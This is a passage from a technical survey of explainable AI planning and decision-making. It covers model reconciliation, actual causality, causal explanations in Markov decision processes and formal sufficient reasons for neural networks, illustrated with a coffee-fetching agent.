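"Ann is out" is complete, and since it is a single correction it is also minimally complete. It isn't monotonic. Ben's two errors about the shop happen to cancel out, and if he later learns only that the shop costs 5, he will conclude that the agent should have gone there. Adding the queue prevents this. The one error left is then the price, and correcting it brings the shop down from 13 to 9, which is still more than 6. "Ann is out, and the shop has a queue" is therefore minimally monotonic. (The table counts a changed cost as one correction. In the paper's notation it is strictly two, because one cost goes and another comes in.)

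The full correction has three items here and is always monotonic, but in a realistic task a full correction can be very long. A shorter alternative is to correct only the listener's mistakes about the actions in the plan. For Ben, this produces no corrections, because he is right about every step of the kitchen trip.

Chakraborti and colleagues also give a looser definition, under which an explanation need only bring the plan closer to optimal. The second row of the table meets this definition because it narrows the gap between the kitchen and Ben's best option from 2 to 1. Completeness is the more useful condition, because the explanation in the second row still leaves Ben convinced that the agent chose wrongly.

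Every correction has to agree with the agent's model. The agent can't tell Ben that Ann's coffee costs 7 today, even though that would satisfy him just as well. It can, however, leave false beliefs uncorrected, as it does when it tells Ben that Ann is out but doesn't correct his belief about the shop. Chakraborti and colleagues note that a planner could deceive people if corrections didn't have to match its model. They defend leaving some false beliefs in place by comparing the agent to doctors, who tell patients less than they tell colleagues.

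One example is a robot that must tuck in its arm and crouch before it moves. The tucking action does both, but an observer knows none of this. Telling the observer that moving requires a tucked arm is enough to make the plan optimal in the observer's model. If the observer then learns that moving also requires crouching, the plan stops making sense, because the observer expects a separate crouching step. A monotonic explanation therefore has to include the fact that tucking also lowers the body.

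A program finds a minimally complete explanation by starting from the listener's model and trying single corrections, then pairs, and so on, until the plan becomes optimal. It finds a minimally monotonic explanation by starting from the agent's model and putting the listener's errors back, looking for the largest set that can safely remain. In Ben's case, that set contains only the price of the shop.

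Chakraborti and colleagues tested this by deleting random preconditions and effects from the agent's model to create an artificial listener. In a block-stacking task with ten differences between the models, a complete explanation needed only two or three corrections. In a logistics task with five differences, it needed four or five, so it was little or no shorter than correcting every difference. For one block-stacking problem, finding the corrections took 18 seconds with three differences and nearly two hours with ten.

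### The same idea in logic

Vasileiou, Yeoh and Son (2020), in *On the Relationship Between KR Approaches for Explainable Planning*, replace the two planning models with two knowledge bases, which are sets of logical formulas. The agent's knowledge base, KBₐ, entails some claim φ, such as "this plan is optimal", and the listener's, KBₕ, does not. An explanation is a set of formulas ε from KBₐ such that

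(KBₕ ∪ ε) \ γ ⊨ φ

where γ contains the listener's old formulas that have to go because they contradict ε. If ε is "Ann is out", then γ is "Ann is in". This closely resembles the template of Fey and colleagues, in the version where new information overwrites the beliefs it conflicts with.

The claim can be that a plan is valid or that it is optimal. A plan is valid for the listener if the listener's knowledge base is consistent with the plan being carried out and reaching the goal. It is optimal if the knowledge base also entails that the goal cannot hold at any earlier step. "Optimal" here means shortest, so the coffee costs would have to be expressed as numbers of steps.

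The definition also requires ε to entail φ by itself, which changes the answer for Ben. Deriving from the agent's formulas that the kitchen is cheapest requires Ann's absence, the shop's price and the queue, so ε has to contain all three, together with some things Ben already knows. This explanation is longer than the minimally monotonic one but just as safe from later corrections, because adding statements in classical logic never removes a conclusion.

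Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues (2022), in *A Logic-Based Explanation Generation Framework for Classical and Hybrid Planning Problems*, keep this clause in their definition, but their search procedure checks only whether the listener's updated knowledge base entails the claim. If it looked for the shortest explanation, it would stop at "Ann is out". The algorithm can therefore return explanations that the definition excludes because they don't survive later corrections.

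The search remains hard when it is formulated in logic. Vasileiou, Previti and Yeoh show in *On Exploiting Hitting Sets for Model Reconciliation* (2021) that deciding whether an explanation of a given size exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which is probably harder than NP-complete. Their algorithm finds a smallest explanation using hitting sets, a technique that also produces sufficient reasons for classifiers. In the 2022 experiments, the logical method was faster than the original search when explanations were long or plans were short, and slower when explanations were short or plans were long.

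### Forcing the alternative plan

Ben may just want to know what would have happened if the agent had gone to the shop, rather than get a list of corrections. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, answer such questions by making the planner produce the alternative plan.

One study began by showing 15 people plans from three planning tasks and collecting their questions. Of the 168 questions, 157 were "why" questions, and 151 fitted one of seven contrastive forms. The most common form, with 75 questions, was why the plan included a certain action rather than omitting it. Another 35 asked why the plan used one action rather than another in a given state. The rest concerned missing actions, order and timing. Participants knew the planning model well, and people who do not might ask more about the model itself.

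Each form of question becomes a constraint φ on plans. Krarup and colleagues combine it with the planning model Π to get a restricted model, Π × φ, in which every plan is a plan for Π that also satisfies φ. The planner solves the restricted model. The listener compares the result with the original plan, and can then add another constraint and repeat the process.

To answer "why the kitchen instead of the shop?", the planner must find a plan that includes buying coffee at the shop. The new plan has a cost of 9, compared with 6 for the original. The answer is this difference of 3, and the steps of the new plan, including the wait in the queue, show where it comes from. For "why the kitchen instead of Ann's office?", the restricted model has no plan. This is informative, but Ben still has to work out that the reason is Ann's absence, which model reconciliation would have included in the explanation.

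The planner may never have evaluated the shop until Ben asked, so the comparison plan is not a record of how it chose the original plan. If the original plan was optimal, the comparison still shows that the shop could not have been better. But many planners don't guarantee optimal plans, so the forced alternative may be better. Krarup and colleagues treat this as a benefit, because a sceptical expert can use it to improve the plan.

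This formal framework precisely defines the questions and which plans count as alternatives, and anyone can check that a returned plan satisfies the constraint. It defines less precisely when the listener has an explanation. The process ends when the listener is satisfied, which may mean keeping their own plan and rejecting the agent's.

### Plans with continuous change

All these examples model the world as a series of separate steps. A hybrid system combines such steps with continuous change. For example, a delivery truck's route is a series of discrete choices, but its fuel drains continuously, and the truck stalls when the tank is empty.

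Planning for hybrid systems is undecidable in general, which means no program can determine in every case whether a plan exists. No general planner finds optimal plans for these systems, so Vasileiou and colleagues explain only validity in this setting. In the coffee example, this would leave Ben's question about the office unanswered, because he already accepts that the kitchen plan works.

Vasileiou and colleagues gave people a model in which a truck burned one gallon of fuel per mile, when it really burned two, so their plans skipped a necessary fuel stop. After seeing an explanation of the model's error, 32 of 35 participants corrected their plans. In a control group told only which actions were wrong, 9 of 37 did.

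Undecidability also makes contrastive questions hard to answer. If a planner finds no plan that goes to the shop, there may be none, or the planner may have stopped searching too early. Sarwar (2025) addresses this problem in *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems*, a thesis that appeared online in April 2026. Like Krarup and colleagues, Sarwar turns each question into a modified model and plans again. If this produces no plan, a separate analysis tries to prove that none exists within a fixed bound. This doesn't settle whether a plan exists beyond that bound, but it distinguishes a proof that there is no plan within it from a failure to find one.

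Sarwar also adapts model reconciliation to tasks that have no solution. The agent knows the task is impossible but the listener doesn't, so the explanation has to correct whatever makes it look possible. The method follows possible paths to the goal and uses linear programming to find an irreducible infeasible set, which is a set of constraints that cannot all hold together but could if any one were removed. Suppose a robot has to travel ten metres in five seconds at no more than one metre per second. Dropping any of these three constraints would make the task possible, so together they are the explanation. A second method finds waypoints that any solution would have to pass through and uses them to split the task into smaller problems that are easier to check.

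### When the agent does not know the listener's model

In the truck experiment, the explanation could address the participants' error because the experimenters had planted that error. They also excluded anyone whose plan did not fit the model they had supplied. Agents outside a laboratory rarely know the listener's model in advance. Chakraborti and colleagues recognised that an agent would have to learn this model, but they assumed it was given so that they could concentrate on producing explanations.

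An explanation can fail if the agent is wrong about what the listener believes. Suppose the agent thinks Ben knows that Ann is out and that the shop costs 5, and is unaware only of the queue. In this assumed model, the shop costs less than the kitchen, which costs 6, so the minimally complete explanation is "there is a queue at the shop". But Ben still thinks Ann is in her office, so the statement, though true, does not explain the plan to him.

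One remedy is to allow for several possible listeners. Chakraborti and colleagues suggest using a probability distribution over models and refining it through dialogue. If the agent can't tell whether it is talking to the real Ben or the imagined one, it can say "Ann is out, and there is a queue at the shop", which is complete for both. Explanations tend to get longer as they have to suit more listeners. In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) discuss this kind of uncertainty, as well as assuming one of a few typical models and working without an explicit model of the listener.

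The strict logical definition avoids the problem differently. If the explanation ε entails the claim by itself, it works for any listener who accepts it and gives up whatever contradicts it. Such explanations are also longer, because the agent has to include things the listener may already know.

Krarup and colleagues do without a model of the listener. The listener asks about what matters to them, and the agent needs only a shared vocabulary for actions and objects. This is probably the most practical approach when people know what to ask. It helps less when they don't think to ask about something they have missed, such as the queue.

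The assumption that the agent already has the person's model is especially hard to defend in robotics. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) calls it unrealistic, since a person would have to tell the robot everything they believe. Its method produces explanations without representing the person's model explicitly, and it covers disagreements about the current state of the world as well as about whether a plan is optimal.

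A second problem with such disagreements is that the agent may be the one who is wrong. Vasileiou and colleagues explicitly assume that the agent's model is correct and complete. If a camera has failed to spot Ann behind her monitor, the agent will replace Ben's true belief that she is in with a false one. The explanation meets every definition above but makes Ben's model worse. Chakraborti and colleagues mention that a listener could instead use the explanation to argue for a change in the agent's model, but their definitions cover only corrections to the listener's model.

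Finally, the listener has to be able to use the corrections. A complete explanation makes the plan optimal in the listener's model, but they will see this only if they can work out what is optimal, which is easy with three places to get coffee but not with a warehouse full of robots. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati concede that people are not perfectly rational, though they report that studies have found the explanations useful anyway. Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2025) treat the gap in reasoning ability as a separate problem and have the agent simplify the model before explaining. Their example is a robot chef explaining why it can't bake a cake.

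## Causes of a decision

Logical accounts of plans explain a claim about a plan with statements that imply it, but a statement can imply something without explaining it. Given the angle of the sun, the length of a shadow implies the height of the flagpole that casts it, yet the shadow does not explain the height. Halpern and Pearl (2008) use this example in *Causes and Explanations* to argue against definitions of explanation based on logical implication. They require an explanation to cite causes, so they first need an exact definition of a cause.

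### Structural causal models

Their account uses structural causal models, which consist of variables and equations. Each equation states how one variable depends on others. Some variables get their values from outside the model, and the equations determine the rest, provided that no variable depends on itself, directly or indirectly.

The variables for the coffee agent are the destination D and the four facts A, C, K and M, each of which is 1 if true and 0 if false. Outside circumstances set the facts, and the agent's rule is the equation for D. Today A is 0, the other three facts are 1, and D is the kitchen.

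Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation with a fixed value and recomputing everything that depends on it. If we set A to 1, D becomes Ann's office. If we instead set D to Ann's office, say by carrying the agent there, A stays at 0, because moving the agent doesn't bring Ann back. Interventions therefore give the model a direction that logical implication lacks.

### From "but for" to actual cause

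Under the law's but-for test, a fact is a cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. Ann's absence passes, since the agent would have gone to her office if she had been in. The agent's own card fails, because without it the agent would have taken a colleague's card and still gone to the kitchen. The colleague's card also fails, because the agent had its own. Neither card therefore counts as a cause of the trip to the kitchen, although without either card the agent would have gone to the shop.

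Halpern and Pearl published a definition in 2001 that handles such cases and revised it in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, changed it again. In every version, a fact or combination of facts X is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. X and the outcome both occurred.
2. Changing X would have prevented the outcome, possibly with some other variables held at particular values.
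3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

The versions differ over the second condition. The 2005 version allows the other variables to take values they did not have. To avoid counting too many causes, it requires that, as long as X keeps its actual value, the outcome still occurs when any or all of those variables change, even if any of the remaining variables are held at their actual values. The 2001 version considered only changing all of those variables at once. Suppose one person loads and fires a gun, killing a prisoner, while somebody else has loaded a second gun that is never fired. Only the 2001 version counts loading the second gun as a cause of the death.

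The 2015 version is simpler because it allows other variables to be frozen only at their actual values, so the safeguard holds automatically.

Under the 2005 version, we may suppose that the colleague's card is missing. The trip then depends on the agent's own card, so that card is a cause. Under the 2015 version, the colleague's card has to stay available, so removing the agent's card changes nothing. Only removing both cards diverts the agent, so the two cards together are one cause and each is part of it.

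| Fact | "But for" test | 2001 and 2005 versions | 2015 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann was out | Cause | Cause | Cause |
| The agent had its own card | Not a cause | Cause | Part of a cause |
| A colleague's card was available | Not a cause | Cause | Part of a cause |
| The agent had money | Not a cause | Not a cause | Not a cause |

All versions agree about money because it never affects whether the agent goes to the kitchen, only what the agent does when it can't. The 2015 version is also easier to compute, since checking whether a single fact is a cause is NP-complete under it but Σ₂ᵖ-complete under the 2001 version. Halpern knows of no way to prove that any definition is the right one, and judges definitions by their usefulness and how well they handle examples.

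### What the agent should say about the cards

Suppose a colleague asks why the agent went to the kitchen. Under the 2005 version, "because I had my own card" cites a genuine cause. But if the colleague wants to keep the agent out of the kitchen and locks that card away, the agent will turn up there with somebody else's. The 2015 version instead yields "because my card and a colleague's were both available". This correctly identifies what would have to change, but it sounds as if the agent needed two cards. (The definition itself doesn't confuse the two cases. If the machine did need both cards, each would be a cause on its own.)

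*Causal Explanations and XAI* (Beckers, 2022) offers a way to see both answers as correct. It defines a sufficient explanation as a set of facts that guarantees the outcome, and a counterfactual explanation as a set of facts whose change would have altered it. Ann's absence guarantees the trip when combined with either the agent's own card or the colleague's. A counterfactual explanation that concerns the cards has to include both, just as in the 2015 version. A colleague who wants to keep the agent out of the kitchen therefore needs to know about both cards, while one who wants to be sure it can use the kitchen tomorrow needs to know about only one.

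Beckers defines an actual cause as something in between. It must belong to a sufficient explanation with no superfluous parts. It must also have some other possible value that would not have made the explanation at least as good. Each card meets this definition. The second requirement excludes, for example, an office fire that sets off the sprinklers that put it out. If the sprinklers work, the fire guarantees that the building survives. But having no fire would have guaranteed this without relying on the sprinklers, so the fire is not a cause of the building's survival.

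Beckers's explanations also list variables that nobody may interfere with. In one example, a bank grants a loan if income plus five times savings exceeds 225,000, and savings include 30% of income. An applicant with an income of 75,000 and savings of 25,000 would succeed with an income just above 85,000, since savings would rise too. This advice fails if the applicant spends the extra savings, so the explanation has to list savings as a variable to leave alone. The problem doesn't arise in the coffee case, because none of its four facts influences another. Beckers proves that several notions of cause and sufficiency coincide in models like this. Many methods for explaining classifiers assume that the inputs are independent in this way, which he points out is rarely true.

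### What the listener already knows

Whether something is a cause doesn't depend on who is asking, but whether it is an explanation does. Halpern and Pearl represent a listener by the set of situations that the listener considers possible. For a listener who knows the causal model, X explains an outcome if:

1. The outcome occurs in every situation the listener considers possible.
2. In each of those situations where X is true, X is a cause of the outcome, ignoring the requirement that causes be minimal.
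3. No smaller part of X meets the second condition.
4. The listener considers it possible that X is true and possible that it is false.

In the original example, Ben knows the agent's rule and that C, K and M are true, but not whether Ann is in. "Ann is out" explains the trip to him under the template of Fey and colleagues but, surprisingly, not under this definition. Ben also knows that the agent went to the kitchen, which, given the rest of what he knows, is possible only if Ann is out. The fourth condition fails because he can already work out the answer. Halpern and Pearl accept that some events have no explanation for some listeners. This is reasonable for a perfect reasoner, but a real person may ask because they haven't made the inference.

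Suppose a colleague knows the rule but nothing about the cards. From the trip she can infer that Ann was out and that there was at least one card, but not whether it was the agent's, a colleague's or both. Under the 2005 version of cause, "it had its own card" is an explanation for her, because the card is a cause in both situations where the agent has it. Halpern and Pearl say that another definition of cause could replace theirs. But if we substitute the 2015 version and change nothing else, "it had its own card" stops being an explanation, because the agent's card is only part of a cause when both cards are available. The agent would then have to report on both cards. Accepting parts of causes would avoid this.

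Some explanations fail in only a few of the situations the listener considers possible, and Halpern and Pearl grade these by probability. In their example, Victoria has a tan and went to the Canary Islands. If the probability that it was sunny there is 0.9, the holiday is a partial explanation of her tan, with a goodness of 0.9. If it was not sunny, she got the tan at a salon.

A more general version of the definition covers listeners who don't know the causal model, so an explanation can include causal information as well as facts. For someone who already knows that a man with lung cancer worked with asbestos, for example, the useful information is the link between asbestos and cancer. Read literally, however, the general definition still requires a fact that the listener doesn't know, so a visitor who knew all four facts about the coffee agent but not its rule could receive no explanation.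 This gap is serious because people who deal with agents often know the circumstances but not the rule. Model reconciliation was designed for such listeners.

### Causes and foils

Miller extends these definitions to contrastive questions in *Contrastive Explanation*. He starts from Lipton's difference condition, under which an answer to "why X instead of F?" must cite a cause of X and the absence of a corresponding event in the history of not-F. Miller formalizes this as a pair of settings of the same variables. The actual setting is part of a cause of the fact, X, and the alternative setting is part of a cause of the foil, F, in some hypothetical situation that the model allows. The two settings must give each variable a different value, and the pair must include as many variables as these conditions permit.

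For "why the kitchen instead of Ann's office?", the pair is "Ann was out" and "Ann was in". For "why the kitchen instead of the shop?", there are two pairs, one for each card: having it and not having it. Ann's absence doesn't appear because she would have to be out in either case. Miller's definition does better here than Winikoff's filter for goal-plan trees, which kept this irrelevant fact. Miller also proves that making all the changes together would produce the foil. In this example, the agent still goes to the kitchen if only one card is removed, but goes to the shop if both are.

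Miller's definition works with different definitions of cause, so the dispute over the two cards also applies to it. *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations* (2023) builds on an equivalent version that Miller stated directly in terms of ordinary, non-contrastive explanations. The paper describes this version's simplicity as a strength and the privileged role it gives non-contrastive explanation as a weakness.

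### Does the choice of variables decide the answer?

The most natural answer to the colleague's question is probably "Ann was out, and a card was available". Halpern and Pearl don't allow explanations of the form "either this or that", because they found no satisfactory way to define them, and they recommend adding a variable instead. If the coffee model has a variable for "at least one card is available", changing that variable alone diverts the agent, so it is a cause under every version of the definition.

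This solves the problem easily, perhaps too easily. If adding a variable can create a cause, whoever builds the model seems to decide the answer. The coffee agent shows how far this goes:

| Model | Causes involving the cards, under the 2015 version |
|---|---|
| The four facts and the destination | The two cards together |
| The same, plus "at least one card is available" | "At least one card is available", and also the two cards together |
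| The four facts and the destination, plus which card the agent picks up | The agent's own card |

The last row follows a well-known example in which two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, though Billy's would have done so a moment later. Halpern gets the right verdict by adding variables for whose rock hits the bottle. If we freeze the fact that Billy's rock did not hit it and suppose that Suzy had not thrown, the bottle stays whole, so her throw is the cause. Likewise, if we freeze the fact that the coffee agent did not pick up the colleague's card, taking away the agent's own card keeps it out of the kitchen. The colleague's card is then not even part of a cause.

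A modeller could equally well choose an extra variable that reverses the result. Suppose it is "the agent has its own card and no colleague's card is available", and the agent uses the kitchen if either this or K is true. The agent still goes to the same place in all sixteen combinations of facts, but now the colleague's card is the cause and the agent's own card isn't. Halpern builds a similar model of a forest fire and considers such results a strength, because the variables reflect what the modeller cares about.

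That reply does little to help a colleague who wants to know about the agent rather than its modeller. A better reply is that an agent's program and execution trace limit which variables are legitimate. The trace shows that the agent picked up its own card. The model in the table's last row describes that step, whereas the reversed model describes a check that the program never makes. The four-fact model is less detailed but not wrong. For a hand-written agent, then, the objection is mostly about how much detail to include. It is harder to answer for a neural network, because the network's internal quantities have no agreed interpretation.

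Even with fixed variables, the equations may not determine what counts as a cause. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, argues that people also judge causes by what is normal, and combines causal models with a theory of defaults. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, but the assassin has already decided not to poison it. The 2005 version counts the antidote as a cause of the person's survival, because it would have saved them if the coffee had been poisoned. Ranking situations by how normal they are can exclude that possibility, but someone has to supply the ranking.

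### Causes inside a Markov decision process

So far the agent's rule has been given. Many agents compute their rule, and a person may want to know which inputs to that computation led to a choice. The standard model for this is a Markov decision process (MDP), which lists the possible states and actions, the probability T(s, a, s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and the reward R(s, a, s′) for that step. Solving it means finding a policy that maximises the expected total reward, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ. The value of a state under the best policy satisfies

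V(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

and the agent takes an action that achieves this maximum.

*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2022) represents this computation with two structural causal models. In the first, facts about the current state determine the state, and a fixed policy maps the state to an action. In the second, the rewards and transition probabilities determine the values, and the values determine the action. Intervening on a reward in the second model therefore shows what the agent would have chosen if it had solved the problem with a different reward. The 2005 definition of cause applies to both models. An explanation in terms of state facts, rewards, transitions or future values only requires naming those variables as the candidate causes.

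In the planning example, when Ann is out and the shop has a queue, kitchen coffee costs 6 and shop coffee costs 9, so the agent goes to the kitchen. We can explain this choice with a state fact, that Ann is out, or with rewards. In terms of rewards, the agent goes to the kitchen because the shop costs 9, and it would have gone to the shop if coffee there had cost less than 6.

One of their examples shows why it matters which kind of cause an explanation uses. A robot that may break down moves across a grid with four goals and a place for repairs, and at one point it turns left. Among the state facts, the causes are its position and the fact that it is not at a repair spot. Among the rewards, the only cause is the reward for one particular goal. Another goal has a high reward but doesn't affect the decision, because the robot will never get there. Repairs earn a small positive reward, so the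 robot plans to have itself repaired over and over. The explanation in terms of rewards therefore reveals a probable mistake in the robot's objective that the explanation in terms of state facts does not.

For state facts, the method also gives each cause a responsibility score, which is lower when other facts have to change before the cause makes a difference. For the coffee agent's rule, the algorithm gives Ann's absence a score of 1/2, because one of the two possible values of A changes the destination without any other change. The agent's own card matters only if K also changes. There are six ways to set one other fact, counting both values of each, and only one of them makes the card matter. The card's score is therefore 1/2 × 1/6, divided by 2 because one other fact is involved, which makes 1/24. The colleague's card gets the same score, and money gets 0. The two cards together score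 1/4, but the final check for minimality removes the pair because each card already counts as a cause. The scores would have been useful to a listener here, because they show that Ann's absence had more responsibility for the decision than either card, which the list of causes does not show.

The method is exact for state facts whenever the states are discrete. For rewards, transitions and values, it is exact for layered MDPs, in which every action leads from one layer of states to the next. An MDP with a fixed number of steps can be put into this form by labelling each state with its step number. In other MDPs, two states can lead to each other, so their values depend on each other, and a causal model of this kind can't contain such a loop. Nashed and colleagues approximate these cases by looking only a limited number of steps ahead and deleting the links that create loops. They also have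 to restrict rewards and probabilities to a finite set of values, and in the worst case the running time grows exponentially with the number of variables.

The second model reproduces one way of solving an MDP. If the agent learned its policy by trial and error, the model can show what an ideal solver would have done with a different reward, but the agent might have learned something else. Participants in a user study preferred the causal explanations to those from simpler methods, but this doesn't show that the causal explanations are faithful.

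### Learned models and whole sequences of actions

In 2020, Madumal, Miller and colleagues proposed a causal method for agents that learn without a model of their surroundings. As Nashed and colleagues describe it, a person first supplies a graph showing which variables influence which, and the method then estimates the equations by regression while the agent trains. The resulting model can be used to answer contrastive questions about single actions. The choice of variables is a practical problem as well as a philosophical one, because training can adjust the equations but can't add missing variables or links to the graph.

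*Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez, 2021) explains a disappointing outcome rather than a single choice. Given a recorded sequence of actions, its method looks for a sequence that differs in at most k actions and would have led to a better result. For example, a doctor might want to know which few decisions could have improved a patient's prognosis.

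The search works backwards from the end. Let h(s, r, c) be the best expected reward over the last r steps, starting from state s, if at most c actions may still change. At each step, the search compares keeping the recorded action, which leaves c changes, with switching to the best alternative, which leaves c − 1. It sets h to the larger of the two expected rewards. This takes polynomial time and finds the optimal policy for making the changes.

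It is hard to know what would have happened on a particular occasion if the agent had acted differently. Suppose a robot can try two doors, each unlocked half the time, and it tries the left door and finds it locked. If the doors always lock together, the right door would have been locked too. If exactly one is always locked, the right door would have been open to the robot. If they lock independently, the chance that the right door would have let it through is one half. All three cases have the same transition probabilities, so no amount of data about single attempts can distinguish between them.

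Tsirtsis and colleagues avoid this by assuming a particular form for the randomness, the Gumbel-Max model. Roughly, it keeps the observed result unless the alternative action makes that result relatively less likely. For the two doors, it implies that the robot would certainly have stayed outside, but that certainty comes from the assumption. This problem is deeper than the choice of variables, because the variables are the same in all three cases.

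Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, try to learn the important variable instead of having someone choose it. They run a trained policy many times, adding a small random shift to every action, to see how departures from the policy affect the total reward. From these runs, the method learns to compress all the states and actions into one high-level cause of the reward. A good compression is consistent under interventions, meaning that shifting the actions and then summarising the run should give the same result as summarising first and then making the corresponding change to the high-level cause.

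Different summaries could in principle pass this test equally well. Kekić and colleagues prove that, for a class of models with additive noise, a perfectly consistent summary is unique apart from its scale and a constant, if one exists. They also show that one exists only for a narrower family of models. In practice, the method produces summaries that are only approximately consistent.

The summaries revealed real faults. One policy for swinging a pendulum upright received more reward when swinging clockwise, although the task is the same in both directions. Another often let the pendulum tip over at the top and had to swing it round again; the method correctly indicated that more torque in the negative direction would have helped. For a simulated robot arm playing table tennis, the method showed that balls were harder to return when they bounced close to the net or travelled towards the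 outside edge of the table. The positions of 400 missed balls were consistent with this.

These explanations describe what makes a policy succeed or fail overall, so they can't be used to explain why the arm made a particular stroke. People also still choose some of the variables. Kekić and colleagues described the pendulum by its angle instead of its coordinates because the angle seemed more natural, and they decided in advance that there would be a single high-level cause with a linear effect on the reward.

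## Sufficient reasons with logical guarantees

Causal explanations depend on a choice of variables, and a trained neural network contains no agreed set of meaningful ones. Researchers in formal explainability, a branch of XAI that uses tools from software verification, work only with the network's inputs and output, which are well defined. They treat an agent's policy as a function and look for a few current input values that guarantee the same decision whatever values the other inputs take.

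### Inputs that force a decision

Let v be the inputs the agent received, N(v) the action it chose, and x any possible inputs. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2023), in *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems*, give the standard definitions:

- A set of inputs E is a **sufficient reason** if holding it fixed forces the decision: for every x, if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in E, then N(x) = N(v).
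- A sufficient reason is **minimal** if taking any one input out of it leaves a set that is no longer sufficient.
- It is **smallest** if no sufficient reason has fewer inputs.
- A set of inputs G is **contrastive** if changing it can change the decision: for some x, xᵢ = vᵢ for all i outside G, and N(x) ≠ N(v).

Today Ann is out, both cards are available and the coffee agent has money. The agent's minimal sufficient reasons are "Ann was out, and it had its own card" and "Ann was out, and a colleague's card was available", the same pairs of facts that guaranteed the trip under Beckers's definition. Each pair needs both facts, because Ann's absence alone doesn't rule out going to the shop, and a card alone doesn't rule out going to Ann's office. Both pairs are also smallest sufficient reasons, with two facts each.

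The two minimal contrastive sets are Ann's absence and the two cards together. In this model, they are the same as the causes under Halpern's 2015 definition.

A hitting set for a family of sets contains at least one member of each set. The minimal sufficient reasons are always the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive sets, and vice versa, so each family determines the other. In the example, each of the two reasons contains Ann's absence and one of the cards, so each hits both contrastive sets, and no smaller set does. Ann's absence alone hits both reasons, and so do the two cards together.

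A set of inputs is sufficient exactly when it overlaps every contrastive set. If it does not overlap some contrastive set, we can hold the first set fixed, change the second and get a different decision, so the first set is not sufficient. Conversely, if a set is not sufficient, some change to the inputs outside it alters the decision, and those inputs form a contrastive set that does not overlap it.

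*EXPLAINER* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2026) presents a language for expressing such questions about a model. An input is necessary if every sufficient reason contains it, and relevant if at least one minimal reason does. In the coffee example, Ann's absence is necessary, each card is relevant but not necessary, and money is neither. Another query finds the largest change to the inputs that leaves the decision the same. Here, that change involves two facts, as the agent would still have gone to the kitchen with no card of its own and no money.

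Sufficient reasons depend only on inputs and outputs. The agent picked up its own card, but the reason that mentions the colleague's card is just as good under the definition. An execution trace would distinguish the two reasons. Similarly, two programs that behave identically always have the same sufficient reasons, whereas Winikoff's definition for goal-plan trees can give them different explanations.

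### Dropping one input at a time

With sixteen combinations, anyone can check a reason by hand. For a neural network, the check needs a verifier, a program that either proves that the output stays the same over a whole range of inputs or finds an input for which it changes. A simple algorithm then finds a minimal reason:

1. Start with every input in the reason.
2. Pick an input and run the verifier to see whether the decision could change if that input were free and the rest of the reason stayed fixed.
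3. If it could, keep the input. If not, drop it.
4. Go on until every input has had its turn.

Suppose we test the coffee agent's facts in the order A, C, K, M. Ann's absence has to stay, because the agent would go to her office if she were in. The agent's own card can go, because the colleague's card is still in the reason. Then the colleague's card has to stay, and money can go. The result is "Ann was out, and a colleague's card was available". If we test the colleague's card first, we get the other reason.

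One pass is enough, because a set that doesn't force the decision still won't after more inputs are removed. But the inputs have to be tested in sequence, since inputs that are irrelevant one by one can matter jointly (Boumazouza, Elsaleh et al., *FAME*, 2026). At the start, either card could be dropped on its own. If we tested each against the full set and then dropped both, the remaining set wouldn't guarantee the kitchen.

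The order in which the algorithm tests inputs can also affect the size of the reason it finds. Bassan and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network that has three yes/no inputs and two possible actions. When all three inputs are 1, the first action scores 15 and the second −4, so the network chooses the first. Fixing either the third input alone or the first two together forces this choice. If the algorithm tests the third input first, it drops that input and ends up with the other two, a minimal reason that is twice as large as necessary.

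One way to find the smallest reason is to find the smallest hitting set of the minimal contrastive sets. The toy network has two minimal contrastive sets. One contains the first and third inputs, and the other contains the second and third. The third input belongs to both, so it alone is the smallest hitting set and therefore the smallest reason.

### Explaining a run of several steps

An agent acts repeatedly, and each action affects what it observes next. Bassan and colleagues therefore extend the definition to a run of k steps, in which the agent passes through states s₁, …, s_k and takes actions a₁, …, a_k. A transition relation T describes the surroundings: T(s, a, s′) holds if action a can lead from s to s′. A k-step explanation consists of one set of inputs per step, E₁, …, E_k, some of which may be empty, such that for all states x₁, …, x_k:

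if T(xᵢ, N(xᵢ), xᵢ₊₁) for every i < k, and xᵢ agrees with sᵢ on Eᵢ for every i, then N(xᵢ) = aᵢ for every i.

In other words, every run that the surroundings allow and that matches the chosen inputs has the same actions.

Suppose the toy network runs for two steps, with inputs (1, 1, 1) and then (1, 0, 1), and chooses the first action both times. Suppose also that the third input never changes between steps. Fixing it at the first step also fixes it at the second, so "the third input was 1 at the start" explains both actions. If we explain each step separately and join the results, we get "the third input was 1 at the first step and 1 at the second", which is correct but half redundant.

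The coffee agent would have the same problem if it consulted its rule at its desk and again in the corridor, and the facts could not change in between. Explaining each decision separately would mean mentioning Ann and the card twice. Longer runs lead to more repetition, because separate explanations do not use what one state implies about the next.

The obvious alternative is to unroll the run by joining k copies of the network into one large network and explaining its output as a single decision. This takes the transitions into account, but verification is NP-complete and becomes much slower as networks grow. A third method, which Bassan and colleagues call incremental, builds the explanation from the first step onwards. While it removes inputs at one step, it keeps all later states fixed, so each check involves only one copy of the network.

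The fourth method works backwards. It finds the contrastive sets of a single step, which tend to be small because neural networks are often sensitive to slight changes, and checks each against the preceding step. Some sets can change the action on their own, while others can do so only if certain earlier inputs also change, so the method adds those inputs and goes back another step. It discards the rest as spurious because no possible run leads to them. The smallest hitting set of the remaining contrastive sets is the smallest explanation of the run.

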